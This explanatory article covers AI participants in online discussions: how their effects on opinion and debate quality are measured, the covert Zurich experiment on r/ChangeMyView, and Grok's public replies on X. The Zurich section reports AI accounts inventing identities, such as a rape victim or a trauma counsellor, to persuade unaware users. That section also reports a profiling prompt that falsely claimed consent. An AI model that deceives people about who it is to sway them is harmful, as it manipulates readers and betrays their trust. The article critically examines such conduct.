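# AI chatbots as participants in online discussions: effects on opinion and on the quality of debate

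## How AI takes part in online discussions and how its effects are measured

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are language models that people can converse with. A discussion thread is a post and the replies to it on a site such as Reddit, X or Weibo, and the person who started the thread is the original poster. Language models now write some of the replies. An AI participant is a language model whose contributions appear in a discussion alongside people's.

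AI participants differ in who puts them into a thread and in what readers know about them. A covert account posts AI-written text while posing as a person, as in an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. A summoned assistant replies in public when a user tags it, as Grok does on X. A platform can also add a bot that replies uninvited, as Comment Robert does under users' posts on the Chinese site Weibo.

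Moderator and discussant bots join a conversation to improve it. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) describes one built for ten-minute group chats about AI in healthcare. At minutes 2, 5 and 8, a language model compares the chat with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts. The bot then picks a missing argument at random and posts it as a question, such as "Have you considered reliability?", with a short explanation. Depending on the group, the bot was called "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)" or a name with an AI label, such as "Alex (AI Moderator)". Similar tools have reached live forums. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes work with the moderators of seven Reddit communities, the largest with 37 million members, on a chatbot that talks to users who post toxic comments.

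In AI-assisted commenting, a person posts comments that a model has partly written. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave some participants a button that produced an agreeing, a neutral and a disagreeing reply to any comment. Other readers saw an ordinary comment under a person's name.

These forms differ little in their software. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) points out that helpful automated moderators run on the same technology as social bots, the automated accounts that imitate people.

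### Opinion change and debate quality

Opinion change means that people hold a different view after a discussion than before it. Debate quality covers whether people give reasons and show respect, how many arguments come up, who gets an answer, and how evenly people take part. The experiments do not support the theory that a better discussion changes more minds, so opinion change and debate quality are best treated as separate outcomes.

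The clearest case is an early experiment from October 2022. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 people with someone who disagreed with them about US gun laws. In half of the pairs, one partner received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, for rewording messages to be more polite, restate the other person's point, or acknowledge that the other view was legitimate. People whose partner had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on feeling understood and respected. Views on gun regulation shifted slightly in all the chats, and the suggestions did not add to the shift. The researchers had predicted this and welcomed it, because they wanted a tool that improves conversation without steering it.

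Møller and colleagues found something closer to the reverse. Among their 680 US participants, those who had a chat assistant beside the thread became more comfortable with AI on social media, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale relative to people without AI tools. The same group rated the other participants' comments as less informative and lower in quality than the people without AI tools did. An opinion moved while perceived quality fell. (The opinion concerned AI, though, and not the subjects under discussion, which were cats and dogs, oats, and universal basic income.)

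Whether a chatbot appears to change people's opinions also depends on which opinions researchers measure. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 US adults chat one-to-one with a bot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican. People who met a bot from the opposing party that agreed with them felt warmer towards that party afterwards, but their own positions on the issue did not change. At least four weeks later, the warmth had faded.

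### How researchers measure opinion change

Researchers usually measure opinion change with an attitude scale, asking participants the same question before and after the discussion and recording their answers on a numbered range. Kim and colleagues first asked each participant to write out a position on an issue of their choice. A model summarized the position, and the participant corrected the summary, then rated their agreement with it before and after the chat. A before-and-after difference alone is weak evidence of the AI's effect, because people's opinions also shift when they talk to each other without AI, as the gun-law chats showed. The useful measure is the change with AI minus the change without it. When a study compares AI comments with human ones, the result for the human comments is the baseline.

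On r/ChangeMyView, users award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, so researchers can measure persuasion by the share of comments that earned one. Unlike survey answers, deltas come from real arguments that people chose to have. But they miss people who changed their minds without awarding one, and they don't measure how far a view moved or whether the change lasted.

### How researchers measure debate quality

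The simplest method is to ask participants for ratings. Møller and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that others' comments were "informative and high-quality", and to rate up to ten replies to their own comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Argyle and colleagues asked whether people felt heard. A conversation can score well on one of these measures and badly on another, so two studies that both report "quality" may have measured different things.

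Counts avoid some of that trouble. Vuk and colleagues checked each chat against their list and counted the distinct arguments that participants raised. Researchers can also count the replies people receive, or the share of people who post and get none. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) ran discussions of Thanksgiving among 221 students. In the threads without AI, 63% of those who posted got no reply, compared with 27% in threads with a plain AI participant, one given no particular character. The 27% figure counts the AI's own replies, however, and replies from one student to another fell from 0.48 to 0.35 per person. Researchers who report reply counts therefore need to say whose replies they include.

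Researchers use semantic similarity to estimate how wide a range of ideas a thread covers. Software converts each comment into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, then scores every pair of comments by the cosine of the angle between their lists. Two comments with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The thread's score is the average over all pairs, so 15 comments give 105 pairs. Chakraborty and colleagues obtained an average of 0.225 for human Reddit threads and 0.541 when a plain model wrote comments for the same posts, so the model's comments were far more alike. When they gave the model personas, which are profiles of traits and writing style drawn from real Reddit users, the average dropped to 0.458. A low score doesn't always indicate a better discussion, because a thread that wanders from Thanksgiving to films will also score lower.

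Participation equality describes how evenly the comments are spread across a group. Møller and colleagues measured it with normalized Shannon entropy, a formula from information theory. If a group has n members and pᵢ is the share of comments that member i wrote, then

E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n

where ln is the natural logarithm and a member who wrote nothing contributes zero. Dividing by ln n puts the result between 0, where one person writes everything, and 1, where everyone writes equally.

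If five people each write 20% of the comments, each person's term is 0.322 and the five add up to 1.609, which is also ln 5, so E = 1. If one person writes 60% and the other four write 10% each, the first person's term is 0.306 and the others' are 0.230 each, for a total of about 1.228. Dividing by 1.609 gives E ≈ 0.76, which looks high for a discussion in which one person wrote more than everyone else combined. With shares of 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5%, E is still 0.48. Small differences in E can reflect quite visible differences in a thread.

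### Study designs and the size of an effect

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly choose which people or groups get the AI. The groups otherwise differ only by luck, so a difference in outcome larger than luck would produce is an effect of the AI. In an observational study, researchers analyse what people did on their own. These studies cover real platforms and very large numbers of posts, but people choose when to tag a chatbot, and they may well choose threads that are already going badly. Threads with a chatbot can then look worse than others for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

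Randomly assigning people to a chatbot identifies the effect of the assignment, but not the effect of the conversation that follows, because the participants help to write it. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine two people randomly assigned to a rude chatbot. One is a therapist, who calms the exchange down within a few messages. The other is an internet troll, who answers with an insult and ends up in a shouting match. The traits that led them to respond differently may also affect the opinions measured afterwards, so comparing those opinions would not isolate the effect of a rude conversation.

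Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into standardized effect sizes. The most common one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores around the average. In Vuk and colleagues' first experiment, groups with the moderator bot raised an average of 16.2 distinct arguments (standard deviation 3.9) and groups without a bot raised 14.7 (standard deviation 3.5), which gives a d of about 0.4. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, warn that these labels depend on the field. They also calculate that an 80% chance of detecting an effect requires about 63 people per condition for a d of 0.5 and about 393 for a d of 0.2.

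A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Møller and colleagues' interval for the rise of 0.41 in comfort with AI runs from 0.18 to 0.64, so an effect of zero fits the data poorly. For participants whose tool suggested ways to start a conversation, the estimate was 0.04, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.27, which is compatible with a small rise, a small fall or no change.

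### Why the number of groups matters

All of these calculations are too optimistic if they treat participants in the same thread as independent. An early hostile comment can worsen the discussion for everyone who reads it, and twenty people replying to the same joke don't provide twenty independent observations of how people behave.

Researchers have disagreed about whether resemblance among group members still matters when people are assigned to groups at random. *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (Fu, Samii and Wang, 2026) shows that it does whenever members influence each other. Random assignment removes the resemblance that arises when similar people gather, but people can still become more alike by talking together. One of the paper's examples is a 2014 experiment with 470 people in 94 discussion groups. If the members affected each other, the margin of error has to be calculated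 from the variation among groups.

Naqvi and colleagues give a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of people per group. ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how much members of the same group resemble each other, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers to 1 if their answers are identical. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same statistical precision.

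Suppose the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.05. Møller and colleagues' 680 participants were in 136 groups of five, which gives a design effect of 1.2 and a sample equivalent to about 567 independent people. Chakraborty and colleagues' 221 students shared nine threads, roughly 25 to a thread, which gives a design effect of about 2.2 and a sample equivalent to about 100 independent people. At this ICC, adding students to the same nine threads could never raise that number above 180, but adding threads would raise the limit. Each of the three conditions also had only three threads, so one unusual thread could noticeably shift a condition's average.

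Comments in the same thread, like people in the same discussion, can influence one another, so an analysis should not treat them as independent. When Chakraborty and colleagues compared the tone of AI and human writing, they had 48,315 human comments, but they averaged these by thread and tested the 120 averages.

### Social bots before language models

Automated accounts are much older than today's chatbots. The first chatbot, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, dates from 1966. According to *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication* (2024), bots could for a long time only follow their scripts, and many did harmless work such as distributing news articles. Twitter, founded in 2006, gave them a much larger audience. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) recounts that the company let outside programs post through an open interface and encouraged developers to experiment.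 In 2010 a small network of automated accounts ran a smear campaign on Twitter against a candidate in a Massachusetts special election. Researchers later reported political bots in Syria and Mexico, and then around the 2016 US election.

*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) cites estimates that 9 to 15% of Twitter users were bots. These estimates are rough because it is hard to separate bots from hacked accounts and accounts that a person runs with some automation. The bots posted more than people did and replied less. Their influence came largely from volume and timing. Research summarized in *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) found that they boosted dubious content before it went viral and aimed replies and mentions at influential users. Most of them could not keep up one side of an argument. In *AI-Powered Social Bots* (2017), Adams wrote that existing bots were not known for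 sophistication, and expected advances in machine learning to make human-like ones possible.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made that ability available to anyone, and it also made human discussion harder to measure. Chakraborty and colleagues took their human baseline from Reddit posts made before the release, to be more confident that people had written the comments.

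## Covert AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested whether language models could change the views of people who did not know they were reading AI-written comments. They ran covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView, counted the deltas that users award to comments that change their view, and reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after a public outcry the researchers decided not to publish the study. Their results remain available in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*.

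### The forum and its delta rule

r/ChangeMyView had almost 4 million members at the time. Users give reasons for the opinion they post, and every direct reply has to challenge or question at least one part of that opinion. Replies further down the thread can agree with the poster or take issue with another commenter. The moderators enforce civility and forbid bots and undisclosed AI text.

When a poster awards a delta, a program called DeltaBot adds a comment recording who received it, as Dönmez and Falenska (2025) explain in *I understand your perspective*. A poster can award a delta without abandoning the original opinion. In one thread, a user who argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than their colleagues awarded two deltas. One came with thanks for pointing out factors the user had overlooked, and the other came after a commenter proposed raising pay for all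 teachers.

A delta can mean anything from a small concession to a complete reversal. It is also a public thank-you for a reply, and some posters may award one to be polite or to end a long exchange.

People who post on r/ChangeMyView are also unusual in that they have asked for counterarguments. The forum describes itself as a place for opinions "you accept may be flawed" (Ho, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). How often comments persuade these users is therefore a poor guide to how often the same comments would persuade people who have not asked to be challenged.

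### How the accounts worked

The researchers used a language model to screen new posts, keeping those that a model could answer without knowing about events after December 2023. They then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as inferred by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments awarded deltas.

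For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies. A language model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament, and a researcher reviewed the text for harmful or unethical content. An account then posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The researchers started with 34 accounts. Ho reports that within two weeks 21 of them had been "shadow-banned", meaning they could still read the forum but other users could not see their posts. The remaining 13 together posted roughly 10 to 15 comments a day. The researchers wrote that users never voiced a suspicion of AI during the experiment, and took this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. The bans complicate that conclusion, because most of the accounts were hidden within two weeks, whether or not anyone had recognized their text as AI-written.

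### The results

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that were still online. They compared the comments with a baseline of people's direct replies to posts and with the records of individual users.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
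| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% | – | – |

The regular users had each posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The experts among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. A percentile of 98.2 means the AI comments earned deltas at a higher rate than 98.2% of the experts did.

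The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* described the personalized AI as the most persuasive. It did have the highest average, but its lead over the generic AI was only 1.2 percentage points. If the 478 posts were split about evenly, the 95% interval for that gap runs from roughly −7 to +10 points, so profiling the posters may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

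The community-aligned model, which was further trained on the forum's own winning comments, did about half as well as the generic one. With so few posts, this difference is only slightly larger than chance would readily produce, but the extra training gave the model no obvious advantage.

### Were the AI comments three to six times as persuasive?

The multiples are the AI rates divided by the human baseline, which was 2.7% before rounding. Luck is a poor explanation for the gap, because the bottom of the personalized condition's interval, 13%, is more than four times the top of the human one. The doubts are about whether the AI and human comments are comparable.

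The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions but had no human-reply condition. People on the forum decide which posts to answer, when to answer and how hard to try. A fair comparison of AI and human replies would have needed recruited writers to answer randomly chosen posts, with the same delay as the AI and from similar accounts.

The researchers' method favored the humans in one respect. They counted only direct replies, which have to challenge the post, and credited a reply with a delta if the poster awarded one anywhere in the exchange below it. This choice matters a lot. In Dönmez and Falenska's collection of political and social threads from before 2016, which includes replies at every level, 7,254 of 864,890 comments (about 0.8%) earned a delta or led up to one. A baseline like that would have made the AI look even better.

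The way the baseline averages comments works in the opposite direction, making the AI accounts look more persuasive relative to humans. The accounts left about one comment per post, so quiet and busy threads counted equally in the AI's rate. The baseline is the share of all direct human replies that earned a delta, so it mostly reflects busy threads, where each reply is less likely to earn one. Suppose two posters each award one delta, one in a thread with 10 direct replies and the other in a thread with 90. The pooled human rate is 2 in 100, or 2%. A commenter of average ability who leaves one reply in each thread has a 10% chance in the first and a 1.1% chance in the second, an average of 5.6%, which is almost three times the baseline. The researchers did not report a baseline averaged by post, so it's hard to say how much of the reported multiple comes from this difference in averaging.

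Selection adds to the problem, because each AI comment was chosen over 15 alternatives, whereas the baseline includes every careless human reply. The comparison realistically shows what an operator of covert accounts could do, since generating and filtering drafts requires few resources, but it doesn't show how a typical AI reply compares with a typical human one.

The percentile ranks partly address this objection because they compare the AI with the forum's regulars and its most successful debaters. With as few as 30 comments per person, luck alone would lift some users' rates well above their usual level. Even so, fewer than 2% of the experts did better than the personalized AI. But experts also choose their threads, and the ranks come from the year before the experiment.

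The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 AI comments (55%) because the posts they replied to had since disappeared. Posters who lose interest or dislike the replies may delete their posts without awarding a delta, which would leave more receptive posters in the sample. This would distort the comparison if the human baseline still included such posts, and the researchers did not report whether it did. The rates in the three conditions imply about 70 deltas among the remaining 478 comments. If the other 583 earned none, the AI's overall rate drops from about 15% to 6.6%, which is roughly two and a half times the human baseline.

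The Decoder reports that the accounts earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments over their whole period of activity, a rate of 7.7%. This is also well below the headline figures, but the comment total probably includes comments that Reddit had hidden, which could not have earned deltas.

Speed may also have helped the AI, because an early reply reaches a poster who is still paying attention. The researchers wrote that their findings held up when they accounted for the time between post and comment, but they gave no figures.

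Some participants in the comparison may also have been bots or used AI. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) pointed out that the analysis assumes no one else on the forum was using AI to improve their arguments. If some people were, and it made them more persuasive, the human baseline is too high and the AI's measured advantage is too small. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, raised the possibility that some of the original posters were bots. A delta from a bot is not evidence that anyone's opinion changed. Neither article estimates how common either problem was.

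### What other experiments suggest

The Zurich experiment had no human comparison, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later provided one. In four experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to a text conversation with an AI or an expert human persuader, without telling them which, and the AI was more persuasive. These were private chats on a purpose-built site, so they don't reproduce a public thread, but the results make it plausible that language models can argue better than most people on r/ChangeMyView.

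Dönmez and Falenska used posts from the forum but didn't post anything on it. They had three language models reply to old r/ChangeMyView posts and asked crowdworkers to compare the replies with human comments that had earned deltas. In 83% of cases, the crowdworkers judged the AI's argument more likely to change the poster's view. They were guessing what would persuade someone else, and may have favored polished writing that would not have moved the poster. But the human comments had already proved persuasive, and all dated from before 2016, so no language model had helped to write them.

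AI comments are therefore probably more persuasive than the average human comment on the forum. The "three to six times" figure mixes the quality of the arguments with the effects of selection, thread size and, possibly, missing posts, so it is not a usable estimate of the difference.

The deltas also aren't evidence that every kind of covert persuasion works. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

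Posters on r/ChangeMyView had invited others to persuade them and knew that the replies were attempts to do so. They did not know that AI had written some of them. The Zurich experiment is therefore more like the open conversation than the eight weeks of stealth, and it gives little indication of what covert accounts could achieve by slipping politics into threads about other subjects.

### Invented life stories

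After the disclosure, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. The experiment covered only 1,061 posts, so the archive must include some activity from outside the experiment.

Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model, Llama 3.3, label each comment for claims about identity and authority. The writer claimed an identity in the first person, such as lawyer, immigrant or veteran, in 42.9% of the comments, and referred to the identity of the person they were answering in 46.1%. Two-thirds of the comments did at least one of these. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

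The comments also relied heavily on authority. About three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience, a broader category that includes anecdotes from writers who claim no particular identity. Only 3.9% claimed formal credentials. In one comment, the AI posed as someone who worked in tech and made up meetings with construction workers who, it said, explained social issues better than most political analysts do.

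Jaidka and Ahmed compared these figures with earlier research on human comments from the same forum. Most human counterarguments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied on personal experience more often than on outside sources. Disagreement was also far more common in the AI comments, appearing in 93.3% of them.

These contrasts are suggestive, but the human comments did not come from the same threads. The forum's rules require direct replies to disagree with the original post, which accounts for part of the last figure. The AI comments also had a median length of 226 words, and a long comment has more room for any given kind of claim. Jaidka and Ahmed say the next step should be to compare the AI comments with human comments from the same threads.

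Jaidka and Ahmed could not directly test whether invented identities helped the AI win deltas, because the archive doesn't identify the condition behind each comment and they studied the text, not the deltas. The Decoder suggested that the invented identities were part of the personalized condition, but they can hardly have been confined to it, because they appeared in 42.9% of comments and one condition would account for only a third. The near-tie between personalized and generic replies therefore doesn't show whether a false biography made a reply more persuasive, since models in both conditions may have used one.

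The life stories more likely explain part of the result than all of it. Suppose that identity claims were as common in the 478 analysed comments as in the archive, and that comments without them did no better than the human baseline. Comments with an invented identity would then have needed to earn a delta roughly 30% of the time to produce the overall rate of 15%. That is possible, but it is far above any rate the researchers reported, and it would mean that well-selected arguments had no advantage without a false identity.

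If invented life stories contributed even partly to the AI's success, the experiment measured more than skill at arguing. Someone who gave a delta to a supposed trauma counsellor may have been responding to what they took to be first-hand testimony, in which case the AI's advantage came from lying rather than arguing well. People on the forum can also invent experiences, and nobody knows how many do. Matching deltas to individual comments would help, but the models probably told life stories mainly on subjects where experience counts, so only an experiment that randomly allowed or forbade the stories could show how much they mattered.

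### The ethics dispute

The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after collecting their data. According to The Atlantic, the moderators asked them to apologize and not to publish, and the researchers refused. On April 26, the moderators told the forum about the experiment in a post. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed comments in which the AI had posed as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse, and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

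The moderators objected to the lack of consent, the false identities and the profiling of users from their posting histories. They also accused the researchers of replacing the "values based arguments" that the university's ethics commission had authorized with personalized ones, without seeking another review. They said they would have refused permission if asked. But one moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to provide data and help to researchers who approached them beforehand (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*).

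The researchers admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Ho reports their argument that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people who have consented to a persuasion study do not behave like the targets of a real manipulator. The researchers also said that the users had asked for arguments against their views, that a person had checked every comment, and that a dozen or so comments a day was negligible among the forum's roughly 7,000.

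Secrecy is partly justified, because people read differently when they know they are being studied. The justification is weaker on r/ChangeMyView than elsewhere, because posters there already expected attempts to change their minds. Researchers only needed to hide that an AI was writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* hid this from its participants but still obtained their informed consent to take part in research. Such a study is somewhat less realistic, but it doesn't require deceiving a community that has explicitly refused.

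The safeguards were also weaker than the researchers suggested. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the profiling model's prompt, which included a false statement that the users had given informed consent and an instruction not to worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder found that one account had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

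Other academics were mostly scathing. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told The Atlantic that the experiment was "the worst internet-research ethics violation I have ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. The experiment can't answer that, because the researchers recorded deltas and the points that other users gave the comments, but did not measure whether the discussions got better or worse.

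Reddit took the moderators' side. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, and said Reddit had banned all the accounts. The company later refined its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

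The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full, but its advice was not binding. The researchers' abstract nevertheless describes the study as approved by the committee.

When the moderators complained, the university replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator. It also called the risks minimal and argued that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate to their importance. After the news media reported the affair, the university promised a detailed investigation and stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. It added that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish.

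The university later distanced itself further, telling Swissinfo for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were involved while it ran. It said responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. This account is hard to reconcile with the earlier warning to the principal investigator. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she had not opened a formal investigation and would first have to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals.

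The researchers eventually offered a "full and deeply felt apology". They never publicly gave their names, and one of them told a colleague they were receiving dozens of death threats. They took their abstract offline, but Retraction Watch had kept a copy. In 2026 Jaidka and Ahmed still had to cite the abstract as the work of anonymous authors.

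## Chatbots in public threads: Grok on X and Comment Robert on Weibo

Grok and Comment Robert post under their own names, unlike the covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView, so readers know that a chatbot wrote the reply. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok, and Weibo runs Comment Robert.

### How tagging works

X users have been able to question Grok in public since March 2025. A user includes "@grok" in a post or reply, usually with a question, and Grok posts an answer beneath it. According to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, users could continue the exchange by replying to Grok without tagging it again, but Grok did not respond to a follow-up when the outlet tested this.

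X users can also have Grok explain a post more privately, by pressing a button on the post that opens a chat window. When a user tags Grok instead, the original poster and everyone else in the thread can see the question and answer, dispute the answer or ask Grok something else. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1,000 exchanges in their original threads and found Grok in roles that are uncommon in private chats. It acted as a "truth arbiter" when several users disagreed about a question, and as an "adversary" when it took a position against a user.

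Grok replies when a user tags it, but that user is often not the person whose post is under discussion. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 pairs of user prompts and Grok replies from the first twelve weeks of public tagging. Users wrote 79.8% of the prompts as replies in existing threads. Many original posters must therefore have received Grok replies they had not asked for, as happens with Comment Robert.

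Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to 62% of requests between August and November 2025, when free accounts had stricter usage limits than paid ones. In March 2026, X went further and restricted tagging Grok to paying subscribers. Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) dates the change to March 12, and Futurism's *Chopping Grok* reported that free users who tagged Grok got a notice about subscriptions. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the restriction applied only at times of high demand. The usage figures below all come from before the restriction, when free users could also tag Grok.

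### What people ask Grok for

Bobek and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts by purpose.

| Purpose | Example | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "Where does this surname originate from?" | 36.6% |
| Verification | "Is this true?" | 17.8% |
| Debate | "Who is right?" | 12.5% |
| Humor | "Based on my posts, roast me" | 9.9% |
| Explaining or translating a post | "Explain this post" | 4.4% |
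| Harassment | "Define woke for this idiot" | 0.4% |
| Casual chat, image generation and other | "What color do you prefer?" | 18.4% |

The model's labels matched those of two research assistants only moderately well, so the percentages are approximate. Politics came up in 38.0% of the exchanges and entertainment in 35.5%. Just over half of the prompts were in languages other than English.

Mei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a later sample of 41,735 English exchanges, though they used different categories. About 51% of users' requests were for information, 21.7% were for fact-checks, 12.8% were for opinions or advice, and 12.4% were creative. Fact-checks were more common deep in threads, while creative and opinion requests were more common at the start.

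The most common message to Grok in its first six months was "@grok is this true?", according to the publication Indicator. Indicator also cites an estimate that fact-checks made up just 7.6% of interactions with Grok and Perplexity, a similar bot. That share evidently depends a lot on how researchers define a fact-check.

Some users who ask Grok whether a post is true aren't looking for an answer. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 with phrases such as "is this true". A language model classified 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question, and in spot checks the researchers found users who tagged Grok to mock a poster. Users who already disbelieve a post can tag Grok to show their disbelief publicly.

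In a sample of Grok's replies, Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users called Grok once and only 1.46% called it five times or more. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow", but a person who called Grok many times could easily appear in the sample only once. If every user had called Grok ten times and the sample contained one exchange in twenty, about 79% of the users in the sample would still seem to have called it once.

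The actual sample was probably a small fraction of all posts calling Grok, since Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million of them in the last week of August 2025 alone. The 76.8% figure therefore overstates the share of people who tried Grok once and gave up, possibly by a lot.

### Speed, reach and Community Notes

In spring 2025 Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply. Wack and Warren found a median of 59 seconds for requests to verify posts in early 2026. Few people saw the replies. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, and Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. One reason is that most of Grok's replies appear in threads that have been running for hours.

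X has another system for checking posts, called Community Notes. Users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, other users rate the notes, and X displays a note under the post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. This process takes much longer. Among the posts in Bobek and colleagues' sample that received notes, the median time from publication was 10 hours to the first note and 21 hours to the first displayed note. On 85.7% of the posts that eventually displayed a note, users had called Grok before the note appeared.

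Of the 69,157 sampled posts that people asked Grok about, 4.9% received at least one note, and X displayed 18.8% of the notes written. Among posts that users had asked Grok to verify, about 10% received a note and 2.2% had one displayed. The number of times users called Grok under a post did not predict whether X would display a note on it, so there is little sign that Grok influences note writers.

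Wack and Warren found the same delay in newer data on 29,294 thread-starting posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Notes existed for 15.6% of these posts, and X displayed notes on 3.3%, typically 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. These shares are higher than in Bobek and colleagues' whole sample, but that sample also included jokes, casual questions and posts deep inside threads, so the difference doesn't show that the two systems now overlap more.

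Bobek and colleagues conclude that users routinely encounter AI-generated context well before a correction from Community Notes. This is true of the person who asks Grok, but probably not of most people who read the post, since Grok's replies get a median of 44 views. A note that is displayed probably reaches many more people, because it sits directly under the post, where every later reader can see it.

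Users who doubt an accurate post can get confirmation from Grok but not from Community Notes, because X displays notes only if they call a post misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none of them. Grok confirmed about half of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, though its confirmations can be wrong.

AI now also writes some of the notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a program that wrote 1,614 notes from November 2025 to January 2026. These carried an AI label and went through the same rating process as human notes. Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all rated the AI notes more favorably on average than human notes on the same posts, though the advantage was smallest on the right. But X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could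 only write about a post after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Unlike a tagged reply from Grok, these notes need the approval of people with differing views before ordinary readers see them.

### Does Grok settle disputes?

*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. The researchers concluded that users often call on Grok as an authoritative arbiter of political disputes. When a user in one thread asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates it would choose on competence, capacity and credibility, Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". Someone then replied that anyone who could not appreciate this was an enemy of the nation.

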